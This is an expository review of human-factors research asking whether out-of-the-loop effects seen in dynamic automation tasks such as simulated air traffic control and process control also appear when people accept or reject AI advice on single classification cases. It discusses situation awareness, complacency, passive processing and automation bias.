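# Why one-shot AI-advised classification may not reproduce out-of-the-loop effects

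## Out-of-the-loop effects and one-shot AI advice

The out-of-the-loop effect is a loss of human performance that appears when automation fails. People who have only been monitoring an automated process respond more slowly or less accurately than people who were doing the work by hand. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, have described the effect in pilots, power-plant operators and air traffic controllers. Much research on AI now studies a different arrangement, in which a person sees one case at a time with an AI system's recommendation and accepts or rejects it. Because both arrangements require a person to catch the errors of a machine that is usually right, one might expect the same loss of performance in both, but whether it should appear in both depends on what causes it.

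Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had undergraduates manage a simulated sector of airspace in half-hour sessions. The sector held about eight aircraft at a time, and the student accepted each one as it arrived and handed it off as it left. The automation checked for conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft that would come within five nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other. The more automated version also moved one aircraft of the pair up to a new altitude. In each session, the automation handled eight of the ten conflicts and did nothing about the other two, though the on-screen indicator still showed it as active. The student had to notice those two conflicts by watching the traffic and intervene before the aircraft came too close.

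In a hypothetical task, a person labels forty unrelated photographs of animals, with an AI suggestion beside each. Most suggestions are plainly right, and the person clicks them. The seventeenth photograph shows a dog, but the AI suggests "wolf". Everything the person needs to spot the mistake is in that photograph, which stays on the screen. Earlier photographs don't help with it, and the person's answer doesn't affect later ones.

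The air traffic simulation is a dynamic task, meaning that its state keeps changing whether or not the person acts, so earlier events matter to later decisions. The labelling job is a one-shot task, made of separate cases that the person sees in full and judges once, with no effect on the next case. Both kinds of task can involve the same subject matter. Before the simulation, Griffiths and colleagues had the same students spend an hour judging 560 pairs of aircraft on converging paths, with no automation and each pair on screen for 3.5 seconds. The students had to predict whether the two aircraft would conflict, as they also did in the half-hour scenarios, but each pair appeared alone and they could forget it afterwards. A one-shot case can therefore require prediction, but it has no history for the person to keep track of.

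### Situation awareness and how operators lose it

Most explanations of the out-of-the-loop effect rely on situation awareness, a concept that the engineer Mica Endsley defined in the 1980s. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley sets out its three levels for pilots: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. A controller perceives that two aircraft are at 37,000 feet, comprehends that their paths converge, and projects that they will be too close in a few minutes. Time is part of the definition, since the elements lie "within a volume of time and space" and the projection concerns their status "in the near future". Perception and comprehension have obvious counterparts in labelling a photograph, but projection does not, because the photograph will not change. An experimenter who reports that AI advice lowered situation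 awareness in such a task has therefore changed the meaning of the term or measured only part of it.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, trace the out-of-the-loop effect to a possible loss of skills and to a loss of situation awareness. They attribute the loss of awareness to weaker vigilance and complacency, a shift from active to passive information processing, and a change in the feedback the operator receives.

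Vigilance is the oldest of these ideas. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) drew on experiments from 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She reasoned that an alarm should therefore watch for unlikely faults, which leaves the question of who notices when the alarm breaks. Plants sometimes have operators keep a log to make them pay attention, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

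Complacency, which means checking a machine too little because it has been reliable, seems to depend on having other tasks to do at the same time. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes an experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues in which non-pilots worked on a flight simulation. When they monitored the engines by hand, they detected over 70% of the faults. When automation monitored the engines while they steered and managed fuel, they detected its failures at a substantially lower rate. This drop did not occur when supervising the automation was their only task. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a wider review, also links complacency to manual tasks that compete with the automated one for attention. Someone who only has to label photographs has no competing task, but a radiologist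 who also has to answer the phone does.

An operator can pay attention and still process information passively. Choosing an action requires first working out what state the system is in, but an operator who watches a machine choose can look straight at the display and work out very little. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, connects this to the generation effect, a finding from memory research that people remember things better when they produce them themselves. Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system and judged the shift to passive processing the most likely reason for the loss of awareness they measured.

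Changed feedback can mislead even an operator who is attentive and thinking. In Bainbridge's example, a controller compensates for a developing fault and holds the readings steady, which hides the trend until it is beyond control. A poor display can also mislead operators. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. Endsley lists as a possible cause that the crew set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. According to Gouraud and colleagues, the unit appeared on the selection button but not on the display.

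Loss of skill differs from the other effects because it develops over months or years and can affect even a fully alert operator. Bainbridge pointed out that a formerly experienced operator who has been monitoring a process may now be inexperienced at controlling it, and liable to make it oscillate when he takes over. Diagnostic skill may also decline, because people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often.

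### The operator's running picture

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, also described what an operator has in mind while controlling a process, which she called working storage. This idea bears most directly on the difference between dynamic and one-shot tasks. Working storage holds mostly the results of predictions and decisions the operator has already made about the process, including planned actions, kept because they will be useful later. It therefore differs from the short-term memory that holds a telephone number. Knowing that a tank is warm is of little use by itself, but a plant operator who also remembers opening a valve ten minutes ago, expects the temperature to level off soon and plans to close the valve when it does can tell at once that a further rise is wrong.

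Operators need time to build a picture of what a process is doing. As evidence, Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over from automation in an emergency has not had that time. They can act quickly on minimal information, or they can act well after some minutes of checking and thinking. Even a perfect display of the present state would not fully make up for this, because much of what the person lacks was never on any display.

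The process keeps changing while the operator works out what has gone wrong. In Endsley's account of the 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, the crew of a Boeing 757 entered an identifier that the flight computer matched to the wrong beacon, and the aircraft banked away from its route. The crew took more than a minute to notice, then spent several minutes trying to find out what had happened, and turned back towards Cali. The aircraft was descending throughout, and Endsley finds no indication that the pilots had any idea how close the terrain was.

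Bainbridge allowed one exception, for failures that unfold within seconds and that no earlier change gives warning of. An operator's running picture of the process would be useless there too, she wrote, so the response has to be automatic. The picture is valuable to the extent that the past of the process bears on what to do now. In a one-shot task it never does, so a person can ignore sixteen photographs without missing anything needed to classify the seventeenth.

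### Stages and degree of automation

Machines can take over different parts of a task, and the usual way of sorting them comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They distinguish four stages, each of which can run from fully manual to fully automatic. Keeping aircraft apart can illustrate all four:

- Information acquisition: the system collects positions, speeds and altitudes and puts them on the controller's map.
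- Information analysis: it projects the flight paths and highlights the pairs that converge.
- Action selection: it recommends that one aircraft of a pair climb.
- Action implementation: it sends the instruction to climb itself.

Within a stage, the machine can do more or less. Wickens gives the example of a collision-avoidance aid for pilots, which may display all nearby traffic or only the most threatening aircraft, and may offer a choice between climbing and turning or simply command a climb. The degree of automation rises when the machine does more within a stage and when it takes on later stages. In the simulation by Griffiths and colleagues, the less automated version highlighted every pair of aircraft converging at the same altitude, including harmless near-misses, and left the student to decide and act. The more automated version resolved the conflict.

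The lumberjack effect is the claim that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. The name comes from the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. Wickens supports the claim with pooled results from experiments that varied the degree of automation, and adds that performance suffers most at the first failure, when nobody expects one. Someone who labels forty images with a fallible aid may see several wrong suggestions in ten minutes. Their average performance across those suggestions doesn't measure how they would respond to a first failure after hours of reliable automation.

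An AI label is also hard to place among the four stages. The label "dog" is both an analysis of the photograph and the answer the person has to click, so it combines analysis and action selection. Nominally, this is a fairly high degree of automation. But in a control room, a higher degree takes away decisions and actions that would have helped the operator build an understanding of the situation over time, whereas the labelling job loses a judgement about one photograph that has no bearing on the next.

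### Two meanings of failure

Researchers use "automation failure" for at least two events that make different demands on people. In one, the aid stops or leaves part of the task undone, and the person has to do it. Return-to-manual performance is how well and how fast the person copes. In another, the aid keeps working but gives wrong advice. Wrong-advice performance is how well the person does on those cases. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that the field has said too little about the concept, which has led to confusion about which failures are suitable for testing its predictions.

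Evidence for the lumberjack effect includes both kinds of failure. In the air traffic simulation, the automation did not act on a conflict. In a robot-arm experiment that Wickens presents in support of the same claim, a guidance line with wrong coordinates led the arm into a table.

When an aid gives no answer, the person loses time noticing the gap and doing the work. A wrong answer can reduce accuracy without slowing the person down, because following it is quick. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared the two in a process-control simulation in which a reliable aid either disappeared or gave a false diagnosis. The false diagnosis reduced accuracy far more. Overreliance means following wrong advice when one's own judgement or the available evidence would have done better.

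An omission error is missing a problem that the aid did not flag, and a commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation. It can be unclear whether an aid has left work undone or given wrong advice. If an aid highlights converging aircraft but misses one pair, a controller may take the missing highlight as an assurance that the pair is safe. This ambiguity mostly disappears in a one-shot task, because the aid has to return an output for every case. For example, an AI system that marks a scan containing a tumour as normal has given wrong advice.

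### Which causes can operate in a one-shot trial

In a typical trial of one-shot advice, the person sees a case with all the evidence they will get. The AI's suggestion appears with the case or after the person has given a first answer. The person accepts the suggestion or chooses something else, then moves on to an unrelated case. Designs vary in whether they tell the person the right answer after each case. Which causes of the out-of-the-loop effect can operate in such a trial?

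One-shot classification does not require participants to build a running picture of a process, so they have none to lose. This removes the most distinctive difficulty of taking over from automation. If the experimenter switches the aid off after twenty images, participants have as much information about the twenty-first as they would if they had worked unaided from the start. The aid is also unlikely to change feedback much, because a suggestion beside a photograph does not alter the photograph as an automatic controller alters a plant's readings. An aid that cropped the image or showed only a summary of it would, however, change what participants see.

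It is less clear whether vigilance suffers. The person has to respond to every case, so there are no long stretches of only watching, but wrong suggestions may still be rare, and attention can decline over a long series of easy agreements. Skills can also suffer if someone labels with an aid for months or never learns to label without one. That loss would last beyond any single case, and measuring it requires testing the person without the aid.

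Passive processing is the out-of-the-loop mechanism that carries over best to one-shot tasks. A person who reads the AI's label "wolf" before looking at the photograph may never form their own judgement. Bainbridge also described the opposite problem, in a study where computer aiding made performance worse because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to his workload. Both problems can occur with a single photograph. But the evidence the person overlooked is still on the screen, so they can recover it by looking again if something prompts them to.

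## The first experiments: route advice and a dynamic control task

Much of the case for passive processing comes from an experiment that Endsley and Kiris reported in 1995. Participants chose routes for a car with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human specialists. Endsley and Kiris compared five levels of control, ranging from participants choosing every route themselves to the system choosing without their involvement. At the three levels in between, the system recommended a route, chose one but waited for the participant's consent, or chose one and went ahead unless the participant vetoed it. The system then failed, and participants had to choose without it.

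After the failure, people who had relied on the automation took longer to decide, and slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. Full automation reduced awareness more than the intermediate levels did. Endsley and Kiris had asked participants about the facts of the situation and what those facts meant for the driver's goals. People who had worked with automation knew the facts about as well as people who had worked by hand, but they understood less of what the facts meant. This is good evidence that passive processing was to blame, because people who had stopped looking would have missed the facts as well. It is weaker evidence that the loss of awareness caused the delay, because the level of control affected both and may have slowed people down in some other way.

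### One journey or separate decisions

Later work treats the 1995 experiment as evidence about people who supervise a running process. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, cite it for the claim that people intervene badly because they have lost awareness of a dynamic process. They also count anyone who accepts or rejects a computer's actions as out of the loop. That description fits a person reviewing AI labels, although the reviewer has no running process to be removed from.

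The route task, however, was probably a series of separate decisions. The evidence comes from an earlier study by the same pair for the US Air Force, *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft* (Endsley and Kiris, 1993), which examined how an expert system should display its confidence in its advice. The study tested 45 Air Force pilots and 45 students on ten still pictures of a cockpit display and then on six written scenarios about driving. For each driving scenario, participants read a paragraph, called up three options with the probability the system assigned to each, and picked one before the next scenario appeared.

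In one of these scenarios, the driver has reached the outskirts of a town, can use only four gallons of fuel and is running late. The freeway would take 2 hours 10 minutes and use 4.2 gallons. A two-lane highway would take 2 hours 30 minutes and use 3.2 gallons, and a one-lane main road would take 3 hours 5 minutes and use 3.0 gallons. The system gives the highway a probability of 63%. A participant can check that advice from the screen alone, because the freeway would use too much fuel and the highway is the faster of the two remaining roads. The scenario reads like one leg of a longer journey, but it states the fuel limit and that the driver is late, so someone who had skipped the previous scenario could still answer it.

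The same researchers ran the 1995 experiment and this driving task, and both had the same subject matter, kind of adviser and focus on decision time. Participants in the 1995 experiment therefore probably also worked through separate scenarios. If they did, the study behind the standard explanation of the out-of-the-loop effect was more like a modern experiment on AI advice than like controlling a power plant.

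If the scenarios were separate, participants would also have had no ongoing process to lose track of, so the delay must have come from some other difference between them by the time the system failed. One possibility is practice. People who had worked unaided had weighed fuel against time in every earlier scenario, while people under full automation had only watched the system do it. The latter may have been slow because they were beginners, and might have sped up after a few more decisions. Another possibility is that they had got into the habit of reading passively and had to break it once they had to choose for themselves. Either could affect someone labelling photographs whose aid disappears.

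We cannot tell from this result whether people would have followed a wrong recommendation, because the failure removed the advice. Endsley and Kiris warned in 1993 that if a cockpit system resolves uncertain data by itself, the pilot may lose information he needs for decisions later in the flight. The result does not cover this danger either, because a self-contained scenario has no later decision that the lost information could affect.

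### Ten levels of automation in a task that keeps moving

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) used a task that unfolds over time. Boxes of different colours and sizes moved at different speeds towards a deadline at the centre of a display. Participants earned points for eliminating a box before it reached the deadline and lost points for each one that reached it. Half-finished eliminations earned nothing, and there were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so participants needed a strategy for choosing between them.

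Endsley and Kaber split the work into four functions: monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They then defined ten levels of automation by assigning each function to the person, the computer or both.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
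| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
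| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Under batch processing, for example, the person decides which boxes to eliminate and queues them for the computer to work through. Under action support, the person still picks the boxes one at a time and gets help eliminating them.

Thirty students each completed four ten-minute trials. Two of the trials tested failures, according to Kaber and Endsley's 1997 account of the experiment. Three times in each, at random moments, control returned to the student, who had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two trials, the experimenters measured awareness by freezing the simulation three times and asking what was on the display, what it meant and what would happen next. If the experimenters spread the trials evenly, each level had only six failure trials, so small differences between neighbouring levels are not very reliable.

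While the automation was working, students benefited most from help carrying out actions. They dealt with the most boxes under action support and batch processing, and let the most boxes through under manual control. Performance was worse when the student and computer generated options together than when either did so alone. Endsley later cited decision support systems as an example of automation that hinders people in this way. Performance differed little whether the student or the computer made the final selection.

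When the automation failed, students recovered more slowly if they had not been helping to carry out the actions. They did worst after batch processing and automated decision making, the two levels at which they had been queuing boxes in advance, taking longer to regain control and then dealing with fewer boxes in the rest of the minute. Kaber and Endsley thought this was because the students were planning for boxes further down the queue and overlooked what was happening in front of them, including the computer's failure.

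Awareness followed a different pattern and varied between levels only on questions about comprehension, such as which boxes had priority and how far along the work was. Students answered these best at the four levels where the computer made the selection or shared in it: blended decision making, automated decision making, supervisory control and full automation. They understood the task better at those levels than when they did everything by hand.

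### Why more automation did not mean less awareness

The 1995 results fit the simple account, in which each additional piece of automation takes a person further out of the loop, reduces awareness and slows recovery from a failure. The results for the moving boxes conflict with that account at both ends of the scale. Batch processing, only the third of ten levels, led to some of the slowest recoveries even though the person still made all the decisions. Comprehension was better under full automation, which leaves the person nothing to do, than under manual control.

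Automated decision making is the hardest level to explain, because students at that level were among the best at comprehension and among the worst at recovery. Part of the explanation may be that the comprehension questions were about the boxes. Endsley separates awareness of the system from awareness of the automation that controls it, and a student could know which box mattered most without noticing that the computer had stopped eliminating boxes. The experimenters also measured awareness and recovery in different trials, so they could not tell what a student understood when a failure occurred.

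Kaber and Endsley attribute the better comprehension to the time that automation freed. Boxes kept arriving while students decided which to eliminate, which left less time to study the display. When the computer made the choice, students had more time to look. The 1999 paper also reports lower workload at these levels, which is consistent with this explanation. In a written route scenario, nothing on the screen moves while the person thinks, so handing the decision to an expert system frees no time that the person needed for looking. It only removes the reason to think the scenario through. Automation can therefore remove work that builds understanding or work that interferes with it, and which matters more depends on the time pressure of the task.

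Kaber's doctoral dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, complicates this explanation. Thirty people performed a dynamic control simulation at five of the ten levels of automation while also watching a gauge. Kaber varied how much of the time the automation was on, from none of it to all of it. The level of automation again substantially affected awareness and performance on the main task, but it had little effect on workload, which depended mainly on how much of the time the automation was running. If the level can change awareness while workload stays much the same, relief from work is at most part of the reason awareness changes.

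The results on the boxes are a poor guide to both the benefits and the harms of one-shot advice. Someone who labels photographs at their own pace has time to look at each one, so an aid that picks the label is unlikely to improve their understanding as automated selection did for the students. They are also unlikely to suffer the harm that came from queuing, because the other photographs don't change while they think about one. A radiologist with a list of urgent scans is closer to the students' position, because time spent on one scan delays the others.

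### The case for intermediate levels

These experiments led to the advice that designers should keep the person involved by choosing an intermediate level of automation, which influenced automated systems for years. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris had found that partial automation preserved more awareness than full automation. Kaber and Endsley extended the recommendation to foundries, nuclear power plants and petrochemical refineries. They argued that engineers too often automate whatever a computer can do and leave the operator with a leftover set of tasks that is hard to train for and quickly becomes boring.

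Their data support this advice better for normal operation than for failures. Students were most productive at levels near the bottom of the scale, and they overlooked the fewest boxes at two levels in its upper middle, rigid system and automated decision making. But they recovered worst from failures under batch processing and automated decision making, which are also intermediate levels. Only action support combined high output with the direct involvement in carrying out actions that helped students recover. "Intermediate" covers too many different divisions of labour to be a design rule, and later pooled results did not show that any middle level was clearly best.

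The recommendation is harder still to apply to AI advice on single cases. Students recovered best when they had helped carry out the actions, but when labelling a photograph, the only action to carry out is a click. The ten levels also differ in who generates the options and who selects one. Labelling can be divided in the same way, since an AI can offer several labels for the person to choose from or choose one itself. However, the students shared that work with the computer while boxes kept moving, so their results may not hold for a photograph, which does not change. The experiment also did not test whether the person or the AI should answer first.

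### Slower decisions and wrong decisions

In the 1995 experiment, people who had used automation decided more slowly after it failed. In the box experiment, they recovered more slowly and dealt with fewer boxes in a minute of manual work, which is also largely a matter of speed. Neither result shows that using automation made people's judgements worse when they had as long as they liked.

Lost time does more harm in a dynamic task. A student who needs several extra seconds to take over may lose boxes that were close to the deadline before acting on them, while a driver reading about three possible roads can take the same extra seconds and still choose the right one. Decision time also depends on factors unrelated to being out of the loop. When Endsley and Kiris varied only how the expert system displayed its confidence, both pilots and students decided faster with the labels "high", "medium"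 and "low" than with percentages, bars or ranks. They also cite a 1990 experiment in which, when the options were close, people decided more slowly when shown probabilities than when shown none.

A study of AI advice that records only accuracy would miss a delay of this kind. Suppose people who have labelled photographs with an aid take twelve seconds to label the first one without it, while people who never had the aid take eight, and both groups label it correctly. The study would show no difference between the groups, even though it had replicated the 1995 result. To look for that result in one-shot tasks, an experimenter has to remove the aid and time the first few decisions that follow.

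## Air traffic control with lower and higher automation

Griffiths and colleagues measured students' speed and accuracy when air traffic automation failed, and found that with higher automation only their speed was worse. Half of the 204 students worked with the lower automation, which highlighted aircraft on converging paths, and half with the higher automation, which moved one of the aircraft itself. When the automation missed a conflict, students with the higher automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve it than the other group, but they resolved about as many of these conflicts.

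### Half an hour in the sector

Each student had 25 minutes of instruction and half an hour of practice without automation, then worked through three half-hour scenarios. One screen showed a map of the flight paths. Each aircraft had a label with its altitude and speed, and a line showing where it would be in 20 seconds. A second screen listed the flights and logged each action by the student or the automation.

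The student also had routine duties while looking for conflicts. An aircraft flashed blue 20 seconds before entering the sector, and the student accepted it by pressing a key and clicking on it. It flashed orange 20 seconds before leaving, and the student handed it off in the same way. If the student forgot, an alert sounded. Every three minutes the simulation paused, with the aircraft still in view, while the student rated workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement with the task on scales from 1 to 10.

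A conflict came up about every three minutes. About every five minutes there was a near miss, in which two aircraft at the same altitude came close but stayed outside the separation limit. For example, two aircraft at 37,000 feet might be on crossing paths. The higher automation sent one of them up 1,000 feet as soon as the student had accepted both, and added an entry to the log. The lower automation coloured both aircraft red or purple, and the student had to judge whether they would reach the crossing too close together. The student clicked on both to separate them. If they were not going to conflict, an alert sounded and neither moved.

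Over the three scenarios, both versions of the automation missed the same six of the 30 conflicts. When the higher automation missed one, the student accepted the second aircraft, which turned green as usual, and both aircraft flew on at the same altitude. When the lower automation missed one, the pair kept its ordinary colour. An alert sounded only after the two aircraft were too close.

### A delay without a clear loss of accuracy

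The delay of 12.1 seconds is a moderate effect, a little under half a standard deviation. The difference in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance, but the groups may still have differed in accuracy. The response times cover only the conflicts that students resolved, so the average delay leaves out any conflict a student never noticed.

Both groups had automation, and no group worked through the same scenarios by hand. The result therefore shows that higher automation slowed people more than lower automation did, but not how much either slowed them compared with manual control. The lower automation may also have slowed students if they came to rely on the colours to show them where to look.

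Lack of practice is a weaker explanation here than in Endsley and Kiris's route task, because all the students had already practised controlling the sector by hand and judged hundreds of separate pairs. Still, students with the lower automation kept practising because they had to judge every highlighted pair, while those with the higher automation could leave most of that work to the machine.

The groups may also have differed in how readily they intervened. Students with the lower automation more often tried to separate near misses that needed no action. People who click on doubtful pairs tend to catch real conflicts sooner, so a lower threshold for acting may explain part of these students' advantage in speed. But the lower automation also highlighted the near misses, and that alone may have caused the false alarms.

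Lost situation awareness is the standard explanation, but this experiment cannot confirm it. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure awareness, because the sessions were already long and the questions would have interrupted the task further.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the benefits that the lumberjack effect predicts from higher automation. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure routine conflict detection, and both groups accepted and handed off nearly every aircraft and were equally fast. Students with the higher automation reported somewhat less workload, but this difference could be due to chance. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that some other studies found no harm to awareness or recovery when the degree of automation was higher.

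### Workload, fatigue and trust

If ratings of a person's state can predict a poor response to a failure, a system could use them to change the division of work before the failure happens. Griffiths and colleagues therefore compared each student's last two ratings before a missed conflict with that student's own average. They also compared each student's average with the average of the whole sample.

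The same four researchers had tried this before in *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022), with 102 students, all using the higher automation. The table shows what followed when a student's rating rose one point above their own average.

| Rating that rose | 2022 study, higher automation | 2025 study, higher automation | 2025 study, lower automation |
|---|---|---|---|
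| Workload | No detectable effect | 1.51 times less likely to resolve the conflict | 2.02 times less likely, and 5.76 seconds slower |
| Fatigue | 5.24 seconds faster, only in students with low average fatigue | No detectable effect | 1.71 times less likely |
| Trust | Slower in students with average or high trust, by 9.79 seconds at high trust | No detectable effect | 1.54 times more likely |

The differences between the two 2025 groups are not reliable, because a statistical model that allowed the groups to differ predicted performance no better than one that did not. With both groups combined, a one-point rise in workload divided a student's odds of resolving a missed conflict by 1.75. A one-point rise in fatigue divided the odds by 1.40, and a one-point rise in trust multiplied them by 1.36. A student who normally resolved 80% of missed conflicts would resolve about 70% after a one-point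 rise in workload.

None of the 2022 results for the higher automation repeated in 2025, even though the students were equally fast and accurate in both studies. In 2022, for example, students who came to trust the automation more than they usually did were slower to respond to its failures, as one would expect if trust leads people to check less. In 2025, students whose trust rose were not slower, and in the combined data rising trust was associated with catching more of the conflicts the automation missed. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that rising trust may have reflected a better sense of what the automation would and wouldn't do. That is plausible for automation that failed on one conflict in five, since students had several chances to learn its limits. But the researchers did not manipulate trust, so a student struggling with the traffic might have reported less trust and also missed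 more conflicts, without either causing the other.

Students in the later study reported more fatigue and workload, which may explain some of the discrepancies. Even so, the 2022 data provide a basis for a system that lowers the degree of automation whenever trust rises, but the 2025 data do not.

Students did worse after periods when they felt busier than usual, including students with the higher automation. This is a problem for the idea that people respond badly because automation leaves them with too little to do. Competition for attention fits the result better than boredom does, although heavy traffic could have both raised the workload ratings and made the next conflict harder to spot. Engagement may also matter. Among students with the higher automation, those who reported more engagement than the group average responded 3.39 seconds faster for each point above it.

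### Noticing that nothing has happened

Research on automated driving calls a failure that comes without a warning a "silent failure", and the missed conflicts fit that description. With the higher automation, a student could detect one only by noticing that the automation had not acted. This is hard because the automation also does nothing when the student accepts an aircraft that is not on course to conflict with any other. In both cases, the log shows the student's acceptance and the aircraft stays at its altitude, so the screen looks much the same. To tell the difference, the student has to look at the right two aircraft and work out where they are going.

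Eight aircraft make 28 pairs, and a ninth adds eight more. The student can rule out many pairs by glancing at altitudes and routes, but has to keep checking as aircraft arrive, even though the automation usually makes the check unnecessary.

Whether people keep checking automation depends partly on how reliable they expect it to be. *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) used a similar air traffic task in which the automation missed one conflict. The instructions told participants how reliable the automation would be, and for some the stated reliability varied over the session. Participants detected the failure better when it came while they expected low reliability. Their trust also grew before the failure, while they had seen nothing go wrong.

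People can become worse at noticing automation failures the longer they watch, even when they have no other duties. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* compared people who had to steer, manage fuel and monitor engines in a flight simulation with people who had a simpler monitoring task. In both groups, more participants noticed a single failure in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten.

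Other duties add to the difficulty of the air traffic simulation because they come with signals and a missed conflict does not. A flashing aircraft shows the student what to do next, and an alert follows if they ignore it. Bowden and colleagues found that automating conflict detection lowered reported workload and made people feel less engaged, but did not improve their performance on the tasks that remained manual.

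Operators also have limited time to act. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* grades failures of automated steering by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. The same measure helps to explain why Griffiths and colleagues found a delay but no clear loss of accuracy. An extra 12 seconds does no harm if the aircraft are still two minutes apart, but it makes the response too late if they are ten seconds apart. The students evidently had enough time in most cases. With tighter deadlines, the same delay could have lowered their accuracy.

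### The same conflict as a single trial

In the 560-pair task that the students did before the simulation, the same two aircraft at 37,000 feet would appear alone. The student would not have to search the map or decide when to check it, because each new pair would be the cue to make a judgement. With no aircraft to accept or hand off either, the student would only have to judge whether the two aircraft would reach the crossing too close together.

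That judgement is part of the dynamic task too. *Operator selection for human-automation teaming* compared people's skill at judging pairs with their later performance when supervising automation in simulated air traffic control. Those with more skill intervened faster and more accurately when the automation failed. But much of the variation between people was unrelated to this skill, so a test on isolated pairs would not be enough on its own to choose supervisors.

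The students judged the 560 pairs without any advice. Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021) added advice to a very similar task in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*. Twenty-four people each judged 2,400 pairs, half with an aid that was right 90% of the time. The aid displayed "CONFLICT" or "NON-CONF" beneath each aircraft's label, and participants had eight seconds to answer. The aircraft were at least two minutes from their closest approach, but participants could not redirect them and moved on to another pair as soon as they had answered. They saw the right answer after a mistake.

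| Advice | Accuracy | Accuracy on comparable pairs without advice | Time for correct answers | Time without advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 94% | 89% | 2.08 seconds | 2.03 seconds |
| Wrong | 73% | 89% | 2.48 seconds | 2.02 seconds |

Since the advice was right nine times in ten, overall accuracy works out to about 92% with the aid, compared with 89% without it. The aid helped on average, but wrong advice lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points and delayed correct answers by less than half a second. In the simulation, the clear harm was a delay of many seconds.

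The two experiments do not isolate the effect of a task that unfolds over time. Strickland and colleagues compared advice with no advice, while Griffiths and colleagues compared two degrees of automation. The failures also differed, since the aid gave a wrong answer and the higher automation in the simulation did nothing. An experimenter could make the tasks more similar by freezing the whole sector and asking whether any pair of aircraft will conflict. That would keep the search among many aircraft but remove the need to monitor them over time.

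Still, people in the one-shot task needed only about two seconds to judge a pair that was already in front of them, so most of the extra 12.1 seconds in the simulation was probably time before the student looked at the right pair or decided to act on it. Harder pairs would take longer to judge, since those in the one-shot task were clear-cut. The conflicting aircraft would pass within 1.5 nautical miles of each other, and the safe ones would stay at least 8.5 nautical miles apart. But a one-shot trial cannot show a 12-second delay because it ends after eight seconds, and it presents only one pair, which removes the search that may have caused the delay.

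Strickland and colleagues also used a mathematical model to estimate how the advice affected each decision. In the model, evidence for "conflict" and for "no conflict" builds up separately, and the person gives whichever answer reaches a threshold first. The advice mostly slowed the build-up of evidence for the opposite answer and added only a little to the evidence for the answer it recommended. If the model is right, people still had to look at the aircraft before answering rather than passively accept a label. They had good reason to look, because agreeing with wrong advice took nine times as much off their bonus score as rejecting right advice.

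People may rely on advice more directly when it is more reliable. In *Automated decision aids*, participants treated a low-reliability aid mainly as an adviser, but counted a highly reliable aid's recommendation as evidence in itself. Participants who did this more also reported more trust.

In the one-shot task, the people whose accuracy improved most when the advice was right also tended to lose the most accuracy when it was wrong, with a correlation of 0.79. This trade-off resembles the lumberjack effect, but the likely explanation is that some people gave the advice more weight than others did, which helped them on most pairs and hurt them on the rest. Losing track of the traffic cannot explain the trade-off, because the task had no continuing traffic to track.

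## Fault-diagnosis advice in a running life-support simulation

An operator can also be asked to accept or reject a single recommendation about a process that keeps running while they decide. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied this with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid named the fault, much as a classifier labels the animal in a photograph, but the oxygen level could drift out of range while the operator considered the diagnosis. The experiments tested both how people respond to wrong advice and how well they work once the aid is removed, so the results can show whether the two kinds of harm occur together.

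### Keeping the capsule within limits

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, first trained 56 engineering students to run the capsule by hand. Normally the system controls oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity automatically. Nine faults can disrupt it, including a leaking valve and a defective sensor. When one occurs, a warning light turns red, and the student has to work out the cause and choose the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes a minute, during which the student controls the affected part of the system by hand. If the student chooses the wrong repair, the light stays red and the manual control continues until the right one is complete.

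Students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon that appeared about twice a minute. They had to divide their attention between these tasks and the diagnosis.

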